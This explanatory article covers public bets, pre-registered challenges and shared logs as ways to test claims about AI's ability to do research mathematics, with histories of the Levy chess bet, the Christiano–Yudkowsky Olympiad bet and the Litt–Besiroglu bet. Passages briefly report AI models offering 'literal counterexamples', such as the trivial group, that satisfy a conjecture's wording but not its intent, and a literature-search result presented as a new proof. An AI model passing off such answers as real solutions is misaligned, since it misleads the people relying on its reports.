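# Public Bets and Pre-Registered Challenges as Tests of AI Capability Claims

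## What are public bets, pre-registered challenges and shared logs?

Public bets, pre-registered challenges and shared logs are ways to test disputed claims about what an AI system can do. In a public bet, named parties stake money on an outcome. In a pre-registered challenge, an organiser fixes the problems and the rules before any system attempts them. A shared log is the published record of everything that happened in a run, including failures. People who use these methods limit in advance how they can explain the result.

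A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a given task, or will be able to do it by some date. "This model can do research mathematics" is one example. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes such claims as a template with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people can argue about the claim for a long time without noticing that they have filled in the blanks differently.

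The weakest claim, that an AI system has done research mathematics at least once with at least one mathematician involved, is no longer in dispute. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Aaronson (2026) reported that day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the 1859 hypothesis as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One proof is not enough to establish how often a model succeeds, on what sort of problem, at what cost or with how much help.

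### How to defend a claim against any result

A company that says its model can do research mathematics could run the model fifty times on a problem and publish only the one good proof. Tao complains that most public evidence is selective in this way, because "successes are announced and failures are not" and the people announcing successes often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost.

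The company can also change the task. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models 200 conjectures, one from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers. Some of the models' counterexamples refuted only the literal wording of a conjecture. One, for a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another, for a different conjecture, was a graph with a single vertex, offered under the label "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Anyone who counts these answers as solved open problems is testing how carefully the conjectures were worded instead of whether the model can solve the intended problems.

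Human help is harder to see from outside. A mathematician who chooses the approach, spots the false step and suggests the repair may have done the difficult part, while the announcement credits the model. Credit can also be disputed when a model builds on earlier human work. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution to a major problem in 88 hours. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes the controversy that followed over what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it.

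The answer may also have been online already. One proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a literature search result presented as new, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

Sceptics can defend a denial in the same ways. They can publish the one failure out of fifty attempts, or test an old model and write about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI capability, measures two such habits, leaving out the configuration tested and making claims about a whole class of models. Sceptics can also credit the entire result to the person who wrote the prompt, or insist that the answer must have been in the training data without finding it there. If a model proves a theorem, they can say that proving theorems was never the hard part of research.

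That last reply may be right. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, argue that most of the important work in mathematics is finding the right question and building a framework for it. But they published this view with their test problems, before releasing the answers, and said that their test did not measure this kind of work. A sceptic who raises the point only after a model has passed did not state that limitation in advance.

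*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. Psychologists call an explanation formed after seeing the data a postdiction. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, warns that researchers who present postdictions as predictions become overconfident and report more false positives.

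### What each device blocks

A **public bet** is a wager with announced parties, stakes, terms and deadline. The bettors agree on the outcome that decides it, so neither side can change the task later without the other noticing. Being wrong costs money, which discourages people from making claims they only half believe. For example, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal and has since conceded, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* recounts. Unless the terms forbid it, a bettor can still win with one success in a thousand attempts, or with a problem that has a known answer.

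A **pre-registered challenge** is a public test whose problems, rules or answers the organisers fix before any system attempts it. Pre-registration in general means recording predictions, methods and pass conditions before the results exist, in a form that others can check. This prevents later changes to the task. If the problems are also unpublished, systems can't simply find the answers online. First Proof, a series of such challenges, used problems that its mathematicians had solved but never posted anywhere, because AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that it was hard to tell whether they had solved a problem or found an existing solution.

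The rules can cover even minor decisions, such as whether to drop a model's refusal to answer, try again or count it as a failure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers to decide this beforehand, since the choice can change the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, asks whether a test's developers published a dated plan with the claims they meant to support and their reasons for including or excluding tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests in AI companies' model reports, requires developers to name the results that could have changed their conclusion.

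Even in a well-designed challenge, entrants who run their own systems can make many private attempts, help the model and submit only the best answer. A **shared log** is a published full record of a run, including its prompts, outputs, tool calls, cost and human interventions. Shared logs let outsiders count the attempts and see what the model and the people each did. They can also show that the model opened a web page containing the answer, but not what it saw in training. Entrants have to agree before they start to publish the log of every run, because a complete and accurate log of one successful run can still mislead readers if the failed runs are left out.

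### Contamination, harnesses, autonomy and resolution criteria

Four more terms come up whenever people argue about such tests.

**Contamination** is the presence of test problems or answers in material that a model was trained on or can look up. For example, a challenge might ask for the proof of a lemma (a small result used to prove a larger one) when an old doctoral thesis already contains that proof. A model that reproduces it has shown that it can find or remember a proof. Mathematicians value that ability, but the test was meant to measure a different one.

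A **harness** is software around a model that splits up a task, calls the model many times and checks its work. One harness might prompt a model for ten proofs, prompt it again to look for errors in each, and return the proof with the fewest. A person who types the same problem once into a chat window may get a much worse answer from the same model. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observed in *First Proof Second Batch* that academic teams can build harnesses that improve on the underlying model's mathematics, at substantial extra cost. If such a system passes a test, the result therefore supports a claim about the model, the harness and the budget together.

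**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system produced a result without human help after someone set the task. The system is fully autonomous if the user only pastes in a problem and collects the answer, and less so if the user reads the draft, says that the third step is false and proposes another lemma. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a user who contributes no mathematics but repeatedly tells the system to keep going over two days and decides when to stop. In the second First Proof batch, the organisers avoided this ambiguity by running the systems themselves, with no interaction once a run had begun.

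**Resolution criteria** are the written conditions that decide who has won a bet or whether a forecast came true. The forecast "AI will do research mathematics by 2030" has none. A version with criteria would be "By 31 December 2030, a publicly available model, given only the statement of one of these ten conjectures, will produce a proof that two named referees accept." This version still leaves some room for dispute, but much less than the first.

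### How this differs from a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to many models, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmarks can contain hundreds of problems, and testers can easily repeat them whenever a new model appears. A challenge with ten hand-made problems has neither advantage, and the First Proof mathematicians declined to call their first set a benchmark, partly because it was so small and partly because they had no formal grading scheme.

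With an ordinary benchmark score, the company that built the model often runs the test, chooses the harness and decides which run to publish. The problems stay in use for years and can leak into training data. Usually nobody has said beforehand what score would count for or against a claim such as "this model can do research mathematics", so one person can read 40% as a success and another as a failure. The same benchmark provides much better evidence if the testers register a threshold first and publish every run.

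Jenne and colleagues sampled conjectures at random instead of choosing ones that suited the models, so their results count the models' failures as well as their successes. The models offered a proof or a counterexample for 125 of the 200 conjectures, and the median cost of each pass over a problem was under two dollars. These results fill several of the gaps Tao identified, but they don't establish that the answers are correct. 84% of the answers passed a check by another instance of the same model, and no outside expert reviewed them.

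### David Levy's chess bet

A famous early bet on an AI capability began at a party in August 1968, when David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, was attending an artificial intelligence conference at Edinburgh University. Levy beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game of chess. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy then invited him to bet money on it.

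David Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat Levy at chess by the end of August 1978. Levy's salary at the time was £895 a year, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Donald Michie, the Edinburgh professor hosting the party, took on half of McCarthy's stake. They shook hands on the bet, but nobody wrote down the terms.

Seymour Papert of MIT offered to join the bet with a term of five years instead of ten. Levy thought this would be unfair to Papert, so they bet £250 on the original term. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, put up another £250. Around 1974 Michie raised his own share from £250 to £500, with a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one that Michie had helped to develop, which brought the total to £1,250. By then the wager was well known. Creative Computing (1977) said that Levy would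 probably collect in 1978 because computer scientists would not have produced a program that could "defeat him in a match".

Levy played the deciding match at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin. The program ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 mainframe in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone, while Levy sat in a soundproof booth. The match was scheduled for six games. In the first, on 26 August 1978, Levy underestimated a sacrifice and fell into a lost position, but the program could not win an ending in which it was three pawns up, and the game was a draw.

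Levy won the next two games with what he called a "do nothing" strategy. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate, and waited for it to weaken its own position. Needing only half a point from the last three games, he decided to try the sharp tactical chess that the program was best at, and lost. He returned to his earlier strategy in the fifth game and won, which settled the match at 3½–1½ with the sixth game unplayed. Some sources give the score as 4½–1½, but Levy's own account and the moves preserved in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* both support 3½–1½.

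The format of the bet mattered because the program won the fourth game. If the bet had been on whether a program could ever beat David Levy at chess, McCarthy and Michie could have claimed the money after that game. But the bet was on a match, and one win in five games was not enough.

The handshake agreement was also loose about the deadline and payment. In a February 1979 letter, reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy wrote that the match took place in August and September, so it ran past the agreed deadline. McCarthy, Michie and Papert still paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki never paid, despite several calls and letters.

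McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque, telling Levy that he did not mind losing. His reason was that he had expected an intelligent program to win, but the progress had come from brute-force programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. The bet did not distinguish between the two kinds of program, so if Chess 4.7 had won the match, McCarthy would have collected his money despite being wrong about how machines would come to play good chess.

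Levy was much less confident after the match than he had been in 1968. In *The Spectator* that November, Levy (1978) called it "far more difficult for me than I had dreamed possible" and thought that a program might well be world champion within a decade or two. He still took a second bet, $1,000 over five years with the computer scientist Dan McCracken, and won it in 1984 by beating the program Cray Blitz. He then stopped betting and instead offered a $5,000 prize, partly funded by *Omni* magazine, to the first team whose program could beat him in a match. Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in 1989, the score he had predicted. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nineteen years after Levy's column.

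## What do the odds of a bet say about what each side believes?

Each side of David Levy's 1968 chess bet risked £500 to win £500. At those stakes, anyone who thought Levy had a better than even chance of winning could expect to profit by taking his side. When the stakes are unequal, the chance of winning needed to expect a profit is above or below 50%.

Suppose a bettor risks R to win W and has a probability p of winning. The bettor's expected profit is p × W − (1 − p) × R, which is zero when p = R ÷ (R + W). This value of p is the **break-even probability**.

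Two bets on AI show how far the odds can vary. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, risked $250 to win $750 from Daniel Litt, who doubted that AI would soon write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000.

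| Bettor | Risks | To win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | $250 | $750 | 25% |
| Litt | $750 | $250 | 75% |
| Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | about 91% |
| Marcus | $2,000 | $20,000 | about 9% |

### Why the odds give only a bound

If Besiroglu cared only about the money, he must have put AI's chance at 25% or more, and Litt must have put it at 25% or less. With the same stakes, they could have disagreed enormously, at 95% and 1%, or hardly at all, at 26% and 24%.

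Marcus could sensibly have taken his side of the other bet while thinking that Brundage would probably win. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they attribute to Brundage's strong confidence. At one point, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance. If they were right, Marcus's side of the bet was worth about $16,000 on average. But both men pledged to donate their stakes to charity whoever won, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Losing $20,000 this way hurts less than losing it outright, which makes the 91% weaker evidence of what Brundage believed.

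Knowing which bets someone would refuse helps to establish their actual probability. A person who will take either side at the same odds believes the probability is close to the one those odds imply. During the 2012 American election, the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, offered a critic a bet. In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out that Silver should be equally happy to bet on Mitt Romney at his model's odds, and could toss a coin to choose his side.

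The odds don't even put a bound on a bettor's belief if the bettor has hedged. A reader commenting on Econlib, an economics site, gave an example from an American presidential election. The economist Bryan Caplan stood to lose $50 to one opponent if Ted Cruz won and to gain $50 if he didn't. Betting markets put Cruz at 14%, so for $8.14 Caplan could buy a contract paying $58.14 if Cruz won. He would then break even if Cruz won and make $41.86 if Cruz lost. Anyone could accept that pair of bets without holding any view about Cruz.

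### The Olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided these problems by publishing their probabilities and staking credibility instead of money. Both work on the risks of advanced AI, but Christiano expected a more gradual transition to it than Yudkowsky did. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would settle within a few years, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

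The bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He gave the medal a higher chance after checking past contest papers, because contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and an AI would get several chances at an easy year.

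Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on which event they were betting on. The Grand Challenge required developers to release the system openly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and gave his probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. In a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about the bet, Christiano noted the confusion between that deadline and the date of the 2025 contest. A system finished that autumn would have met the year-end deadline but been too late for the contest.

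On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

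The **likelihood ratio** is the standard tool for working out how much more an onlooker should now trust Yudkowsky. It is the probability that one person gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave to it. If Yudkowsky gave exactly 16% and his opponent exactly 8%, the ratio is 2. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI would move from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, or from 50% to 67% for Yudkowsky. Someone who had started at 20% would move to 33%.

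If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the first onlooker would have moved from 50% to 52% for him. Failure would have been only weak evidence for Christiano's view because both men thought it likely. Christiano said that Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of credit and he himself an eighth of a bit, where a bit is one doubling of the odds. He also urged Yudkowsky to give a higher probability if he believed one. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, an AI gold would have given a ratio of more than 6 in his favour, but failure would also have counted more against him.

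Even the factor of two is probably too high. One reader of Christiano's post called it "far too strong" and suggested something like 1.05, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them, while onlookers want to know whose underlying model of AI is right. A ratio of 1.05 would move the onlooker from 50% to 51%. Reaching 99% would take seven independent wins at a ratio of 2, or 95 at a ratio of 1.05.

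The result was more informative about AI than about the bettors. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. An onlooker who shared his reasoning could make the same updates without considering who won the bet.

### The case for betting

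In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argues that academics are rewarded more for telling a good story than for being right. He proposes that they bet on disputed questions and that journalists and officials treat the going odds as the current consensus. He quotes an early example from around 1651, when chemical physicians who had been shut out of the medical schools challenged the established doctors. They offered to divide 200 or 500 poor patients between the two sides by lot, count the funerals on each side, and pay the winner 300 florins.

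His main example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed as impossible during his lifetime. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, which amounts to claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His critics could then no longer have relied on ridicule alone, and would have had to either leave the 20% estimate unchallenged or bet money to lower it.

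Tabarrok argues that a bet costs a bluffer more than an honest person. Suppose two commentators both say they are 90% sure of something, but one really thinks the chance is 50%. Each has to risk $80 to win $20. The honest commentator expects to gain $10 on average, and the bluffer expects to lose $30. Tabarrok calls this a tax on bullshit. He adds in *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, that the tax should reduce the supply of bullshit, because people who may have to bet think harder and speak more precisely. Agreeing on terms forces them to say what they are claiming.

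Caplan goes further, writing in Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't are knaves. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author at Marginal Revolution, fears that a betting norm would become a tax on ideas. Caplan concedes part of this in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax*, saying that the norm taxes thinking out loud when the speaker then refuses to back down after constructive criticism. Hanson would likewise expect a bet only from someone who insists that a claim is true, not from someone floating an interesting idea.

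### Objections to reading beliefs from bets

Few professionals would change their behaviour to avoid losing $250. Cowen compares small personal bets to supporting a sports team, since the main reward is pride, and says that people reveal their real beliefs in how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok replies that there are far too few investments to cover everything people have beliefs about, and that even small bets change what people say. Cowen's point still limits what anyone can infer from the exact odds, because a bettor playing for pride may not care much whether they are 3 to 1 or 4 to 1.

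Even the loser of a bet can gain useful publicity. If Besiroglu had valued the attention at $100 whatever the result, his break-even probability would have fallen from 25% to 15%. With stakes ten times as large, it would have fallen only to 24%, so raising the stakes reduces the effect of publicity on the odds a bettor will accept. Repeating the bet also helps. Hanson describes how the bookmaker William Hill took weather bets from the forecaster Piers Corbyn for the publicity, but changed its odds because it kept losing.

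**Risk aversion** may lead people to refuse good odds on something they firmly believe, because losing would hurt more than winning would please them. Hanson finds it hard to imagine that anyone with strong public opinions could not risk $10 a year to build a record. This is a fair reply to people who never bet, but betting so little conflicts with the remedy for publicity, which was to raise the stakes. Many small bets would work better than one large one.

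Money staked on a five-year bet earns nothing in the meantime unless somebody invests it. Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers between named people, invests the stakes and splits the growth equally between the foundation that runs the site and the winner's chosen charity, as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. But the site allows only even odds, which rules out many disagreements. For example, Christiano gave the gold medal an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so at even odds both would have wanted to bet against it.

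Ed Kozdrowicki never paid Levy, and a bettor who thinks the other side might not pay needs better odds. If Besiroglu had thought there was a one in five chance that Litt would not pay, his expected prize if he won would have dropped from $750 to $600, and his break-even probability would have risen to 29%. The usual solution is for both sides to give their stakes to a trusted third party at the start, though this ties up more money.

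### Betting on the end of the world

Hanson noticed that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying civilisation, or on technology making everyone too rich to care about money, even if they expected it. The winner would have no use for the prize. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist could spend the money before the world ended. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

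This bet is also a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner commented under the announcement. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. Converting the odds into a probability that the world ends therefore requires assuming an interest rate. If r is the real rate, T the number of years and q the probability that the world ends, the borrower breaks even when q = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ 2.

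In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. The table shows the smallest chance of doom at which each borrower breaks even, treating the second bet as lasting four years and assuming both would repay.

| Real interest rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2026 bet (4 years) |
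|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The second bet is much better evidence of pessimism, because ordinary interest accounts for little of the repayment. Colburn is effectively borrowing at about 19% a year or more after inflation. He may still have taken the bet for publicity or because he couldn't get a cheaper loan, and $250 is a small sum.

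Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under the 2017 announcement. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, including one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

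### What prediction markets add

A prediction market lets many people bet on the same question and publishes the current odds. Hanson explains how this works with two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. A bank can safely sell the pair for $10, since exactly one will pay out. Buyers then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market's probability of rain is 32%. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying the coupon, which pushes its price up.

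So the price combines many judgements, with more weight for people who bet more. Critics doubt that this adds much in science. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that the way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and most traders will not have run one, so they contribute only opinions. This objection is weaker when the question is about an AI system the public can use, since any trader can test the system on the task before betting.

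In a **thin market**, one with few traders, a single person can move the price a lot. On Manifold, a site that uses play money, one trader reported pushing the price in a market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question from 58% down to 40%. The trader thought 40% was still too high but did not want to lock up more money for years, so the price stayed above the trader's own estimate. Hanson suggests subsidising an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, which makes trading easier but doesn't make the other traders better informed.

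People who bet play money carelessly lose only pride and standing on the site, but the resulting prices can still be useful. Manifold's early 58% was a better forecast than Christiano's 8% or Yudkowsky's 16%, although one question is too little evidence that its traders were generally better judges.

**Inside information** is a harder problem for bets on AI than for the questions Hanson had in mind. He was not very worried about insider trading in science, because "nature has no insiders or employees". AI companies have thousands of employees, some of whom know what an unreleased model can do and when it will come out.

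In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The report, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, also describes an analysis of OpenAI-related bets on Polymarket, where trades are public but traders use pseudonyms. The data firm Unusual Whales, which did the analysis, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

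A flagged trade does not prove insider trading. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined a Polymarket trader whose winning bets on Senate races the New York Times had treated as suspicious. Abrams found that the trader's broader history suggested other explanations. The 13 accounts had no such history, but rumours of a launch can also attract new traders.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). It alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. The markets were about Google's list of the year's top searches (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*), not about what AI can do. According to the complaint,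 he bet that the singer d4vd would be the year's most searched person when the market odds were near zero (Fortune, 2026).

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading because it gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know. The rival exchange Kalshi bans insider trading. Coplan is right that an insider's trades can make a price more accurate, but the insider profits at the expense of other traders, who have less reason to take part if they expect to lose to people who already know the answer. An employee who can influence a release date could also bet on a date and then help bring it about. Bans can also keep prices inaccurate, however. If employees who have watched an unreleased model pass a test obey the ban, the public price for that capability can stay near zero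 until the announcement.

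## How can the terms of a bet be written so that the outcome can be judged?

An onlooker can learn something about two people's beliefs from the odds they accept only if both are betting on the same event. David Levy and John McCarthy never wrote their terms down. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published theirs but still had slightly different events in mind. Bets on AI are prone to this confusion because "AI", "can" and "on its own" each cover many cases.

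The terms need to specify nine things. For each one, the table shows a wording that would lead to a dispute and one that probably wouldn't, using an imaginary bet that AI will be able to prove research-level theorems by 2030.

| Term | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "prove research-level theorems" | Prove or disprove three of ten listed conjectures, in the sense their authors intended |
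| System | "AI" | Any model that the public can pay to use, with any harness |
| Help allowed | "on its own" | The user sends the problem statement and afterwards only the word "continue" |
| Budget | "at reasonable cost" | $10,000 per conjecture at list prices, including failed runs |
| Number of tries | "can" | Three runs per conjecture, with every run on the record |
| Deadline | "by 2030" | The system finishes before midnight UTC on 31 December 2029 |
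| Evidence | "a credible announcement" | The log of every run, and a proof that the judges can check |
| Judge | "experts" | Two named mathematicians and a named substitute |
| Unclear cases | (nothing) | If the judges disagree, both sides get their stakes back |

The tighter wording has drawbacks. An AI might solve all ten conjectures with one easy trick and pass without being much good at research, or the conjectures could be unusually hard. Returning the stakes in unclear cases gives whoever is losing a reason to start a dispute. The bettors could agree instead that one side wins every unclear case, but then the other side should ask for better odds.

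### Litt and Besiroglu's bet on number theory papers

On 9 March 2025 Daniel Litt started a thread on X mocking predictions about AI that he thought were inflated. He thought models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet. Be Giant recounts that, while they were negotiating, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in a top paper by 2030 but was unlikely to produce one on its own. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would do such work autonomously by then.

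Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. He would win if the best AI models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. The system had to work autonomously, without detailed guidance on the mathematics. It could use up to $100,000 of inference compute (the computing needed to run a model, not train it) per paper. Litt would decide who had won.

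Several of these choices were good. If AI makes strong papers common, the *Annals* may become harder to get into, but the bet's standard stays at the 2025 level. The bet doesn't require the journal to accept anything, so slow referees or a policy against AI authors can't determine the outcome. The budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper, so the bet compares AI and people at similar expense.

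Besiroglu still had to clarify the terms within two weeks. On 21 March, Manifold's page recorded that the AI must do novel research, not just write something that could pass for it. Two days later, it recorded that the $100,000 would not rise with inflation. At 3% annual inflation, that sum would buy about 14% less by 2030, a small change compared with how quickly the price of running a model can fall.

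A more serious gap was that the terms didn't specify the number of tries. A trader asked whether a single paper would be enough, and Besiroglu replied by posting ChatGPT's reading of his own terms. Litt then answered directly that he understood the bet to be about a capability, so the AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly. He wanted the bet to serve as a proxy for whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians". But he added that if an AI autonomously proved the Riemann hypothesis before 2030, traders should expect the question to resolve in Besiroglu's favour.

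Another trader pointed out that "repeatedly" can mean two things. It might mean that a few thousand runs, each within the budget, produce more than one good paper, or that a good paper costs no more than $100,000 on average. If one run costs c and succeeds with probability s, the average cost of a success is c ÷ s. A system that spends $100,000 a run and succeeds once in a thousand runs would pass the first test, but its good papers would cost $100 million each on average. A system that spends $10,000 a run would pass the second test if it succeeded at least one time in ten. Someone replied on the page in favour of the average-cost reading and advised the trader to check that Besiroglu agreed.

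Under that reading, nobody can settle the bet from the successes alone, because s depends on the number of failures. Somebody also has to tell the one good paper from the nine bad ones, which can take an expert days. The terms left open whether this work would count as human help or as part of the cost.

Litt was both a bettor and the judge, which would normally be a bad arrangement. He partly made up for it by saying he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in unclear cases, such as a model that writes great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. A judge who promises to decide doubtful cases against himself is easier to trust, but the promise doesn't help if he sincerely thinks a case is clear and his opponent doesn't.

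### How Litt conceded before the event happened

By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones. He also restated the bet from memory, describing papers comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", produced at a cost comparable to that of human experts, by 2030. That version leaves out number theory, the *Annals* and the $100,000. It also sets a higher standard than a typical *Annals* paper, since one trader estimated that the journal publishes around 40 papers a year. And "by 2030" could mean the end of 2029 or March 2030. These differences didn't matter between two people on good terms, but with more money at stake each side could have quoted the version it preferred.

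He conceded in early August 2026, less than eighteen months into a five-year bet. Be Giant partly links his decision to OpenAI's announcement on 1 August that an internal version of its Astra model had produced ten results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reports that each problem cost less than $2,000, or 2% of the budget in the bet. OpenAI's wording, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, could also mean about $2,000 for all ten. Besiroglu's phrase "per paper" avoids that ambiguity.

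Litt told Be Giant that Besiroglu's condition "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. The models' best work still covered only a small part of mathematics, which is close to the case he had earlier called unclear.

Conceding early cost him very little. Keeping the bet open would either win him $250 or lose him $750, while conceding would lose him $750 for certain. If his probability of winning was p, conceding therefore cost him $1,000 × p on average. At a 5% chance that is $50, which he might happily give up for a reputation as someone who admits mistakes. His concession is good evidence that a well-informed sceptic thought he would lose, but it is not evidence that an AI had written an *Annals*-quality paper by itself. People who keep records of bets should list a conceded bet separately from one the judge decided on the agreed terms.

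### Would the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have counted?

Three months after Litt conceded, Levent Alpöge announced the proof that Litt had named as an exception. Nobody had to rule on it, but the case is a good test of how clearly the word "autonomously" can be applied.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of how he and Anthropic's model Claude found the proof. He says he began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

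Under the written terms, Besiroglu should not have won with this proof. Choosing the setting in which to look for a proof is guidance about the mathematics, and it can be the hardest part of the work. Litt's exception waived only the need to repeat the feat, so the AI still had to produce the proof autonomously.

Besiroglu could reasonably have replied that the terms ruled out only "detailed" guidance, and that a few suggestions about where to look are not very detailed next to a proof of 17 million lines. He could also have reminded Litt of his promise about unclear cases. To answer him, Litt would have needed to see what Alpöge typed and when, but the terms didn't require anyone to publish a log. One trader on Manifold had been wary of betting against Besiroglu because a company could claim an autonomous result while people in the background gave a lot of help.

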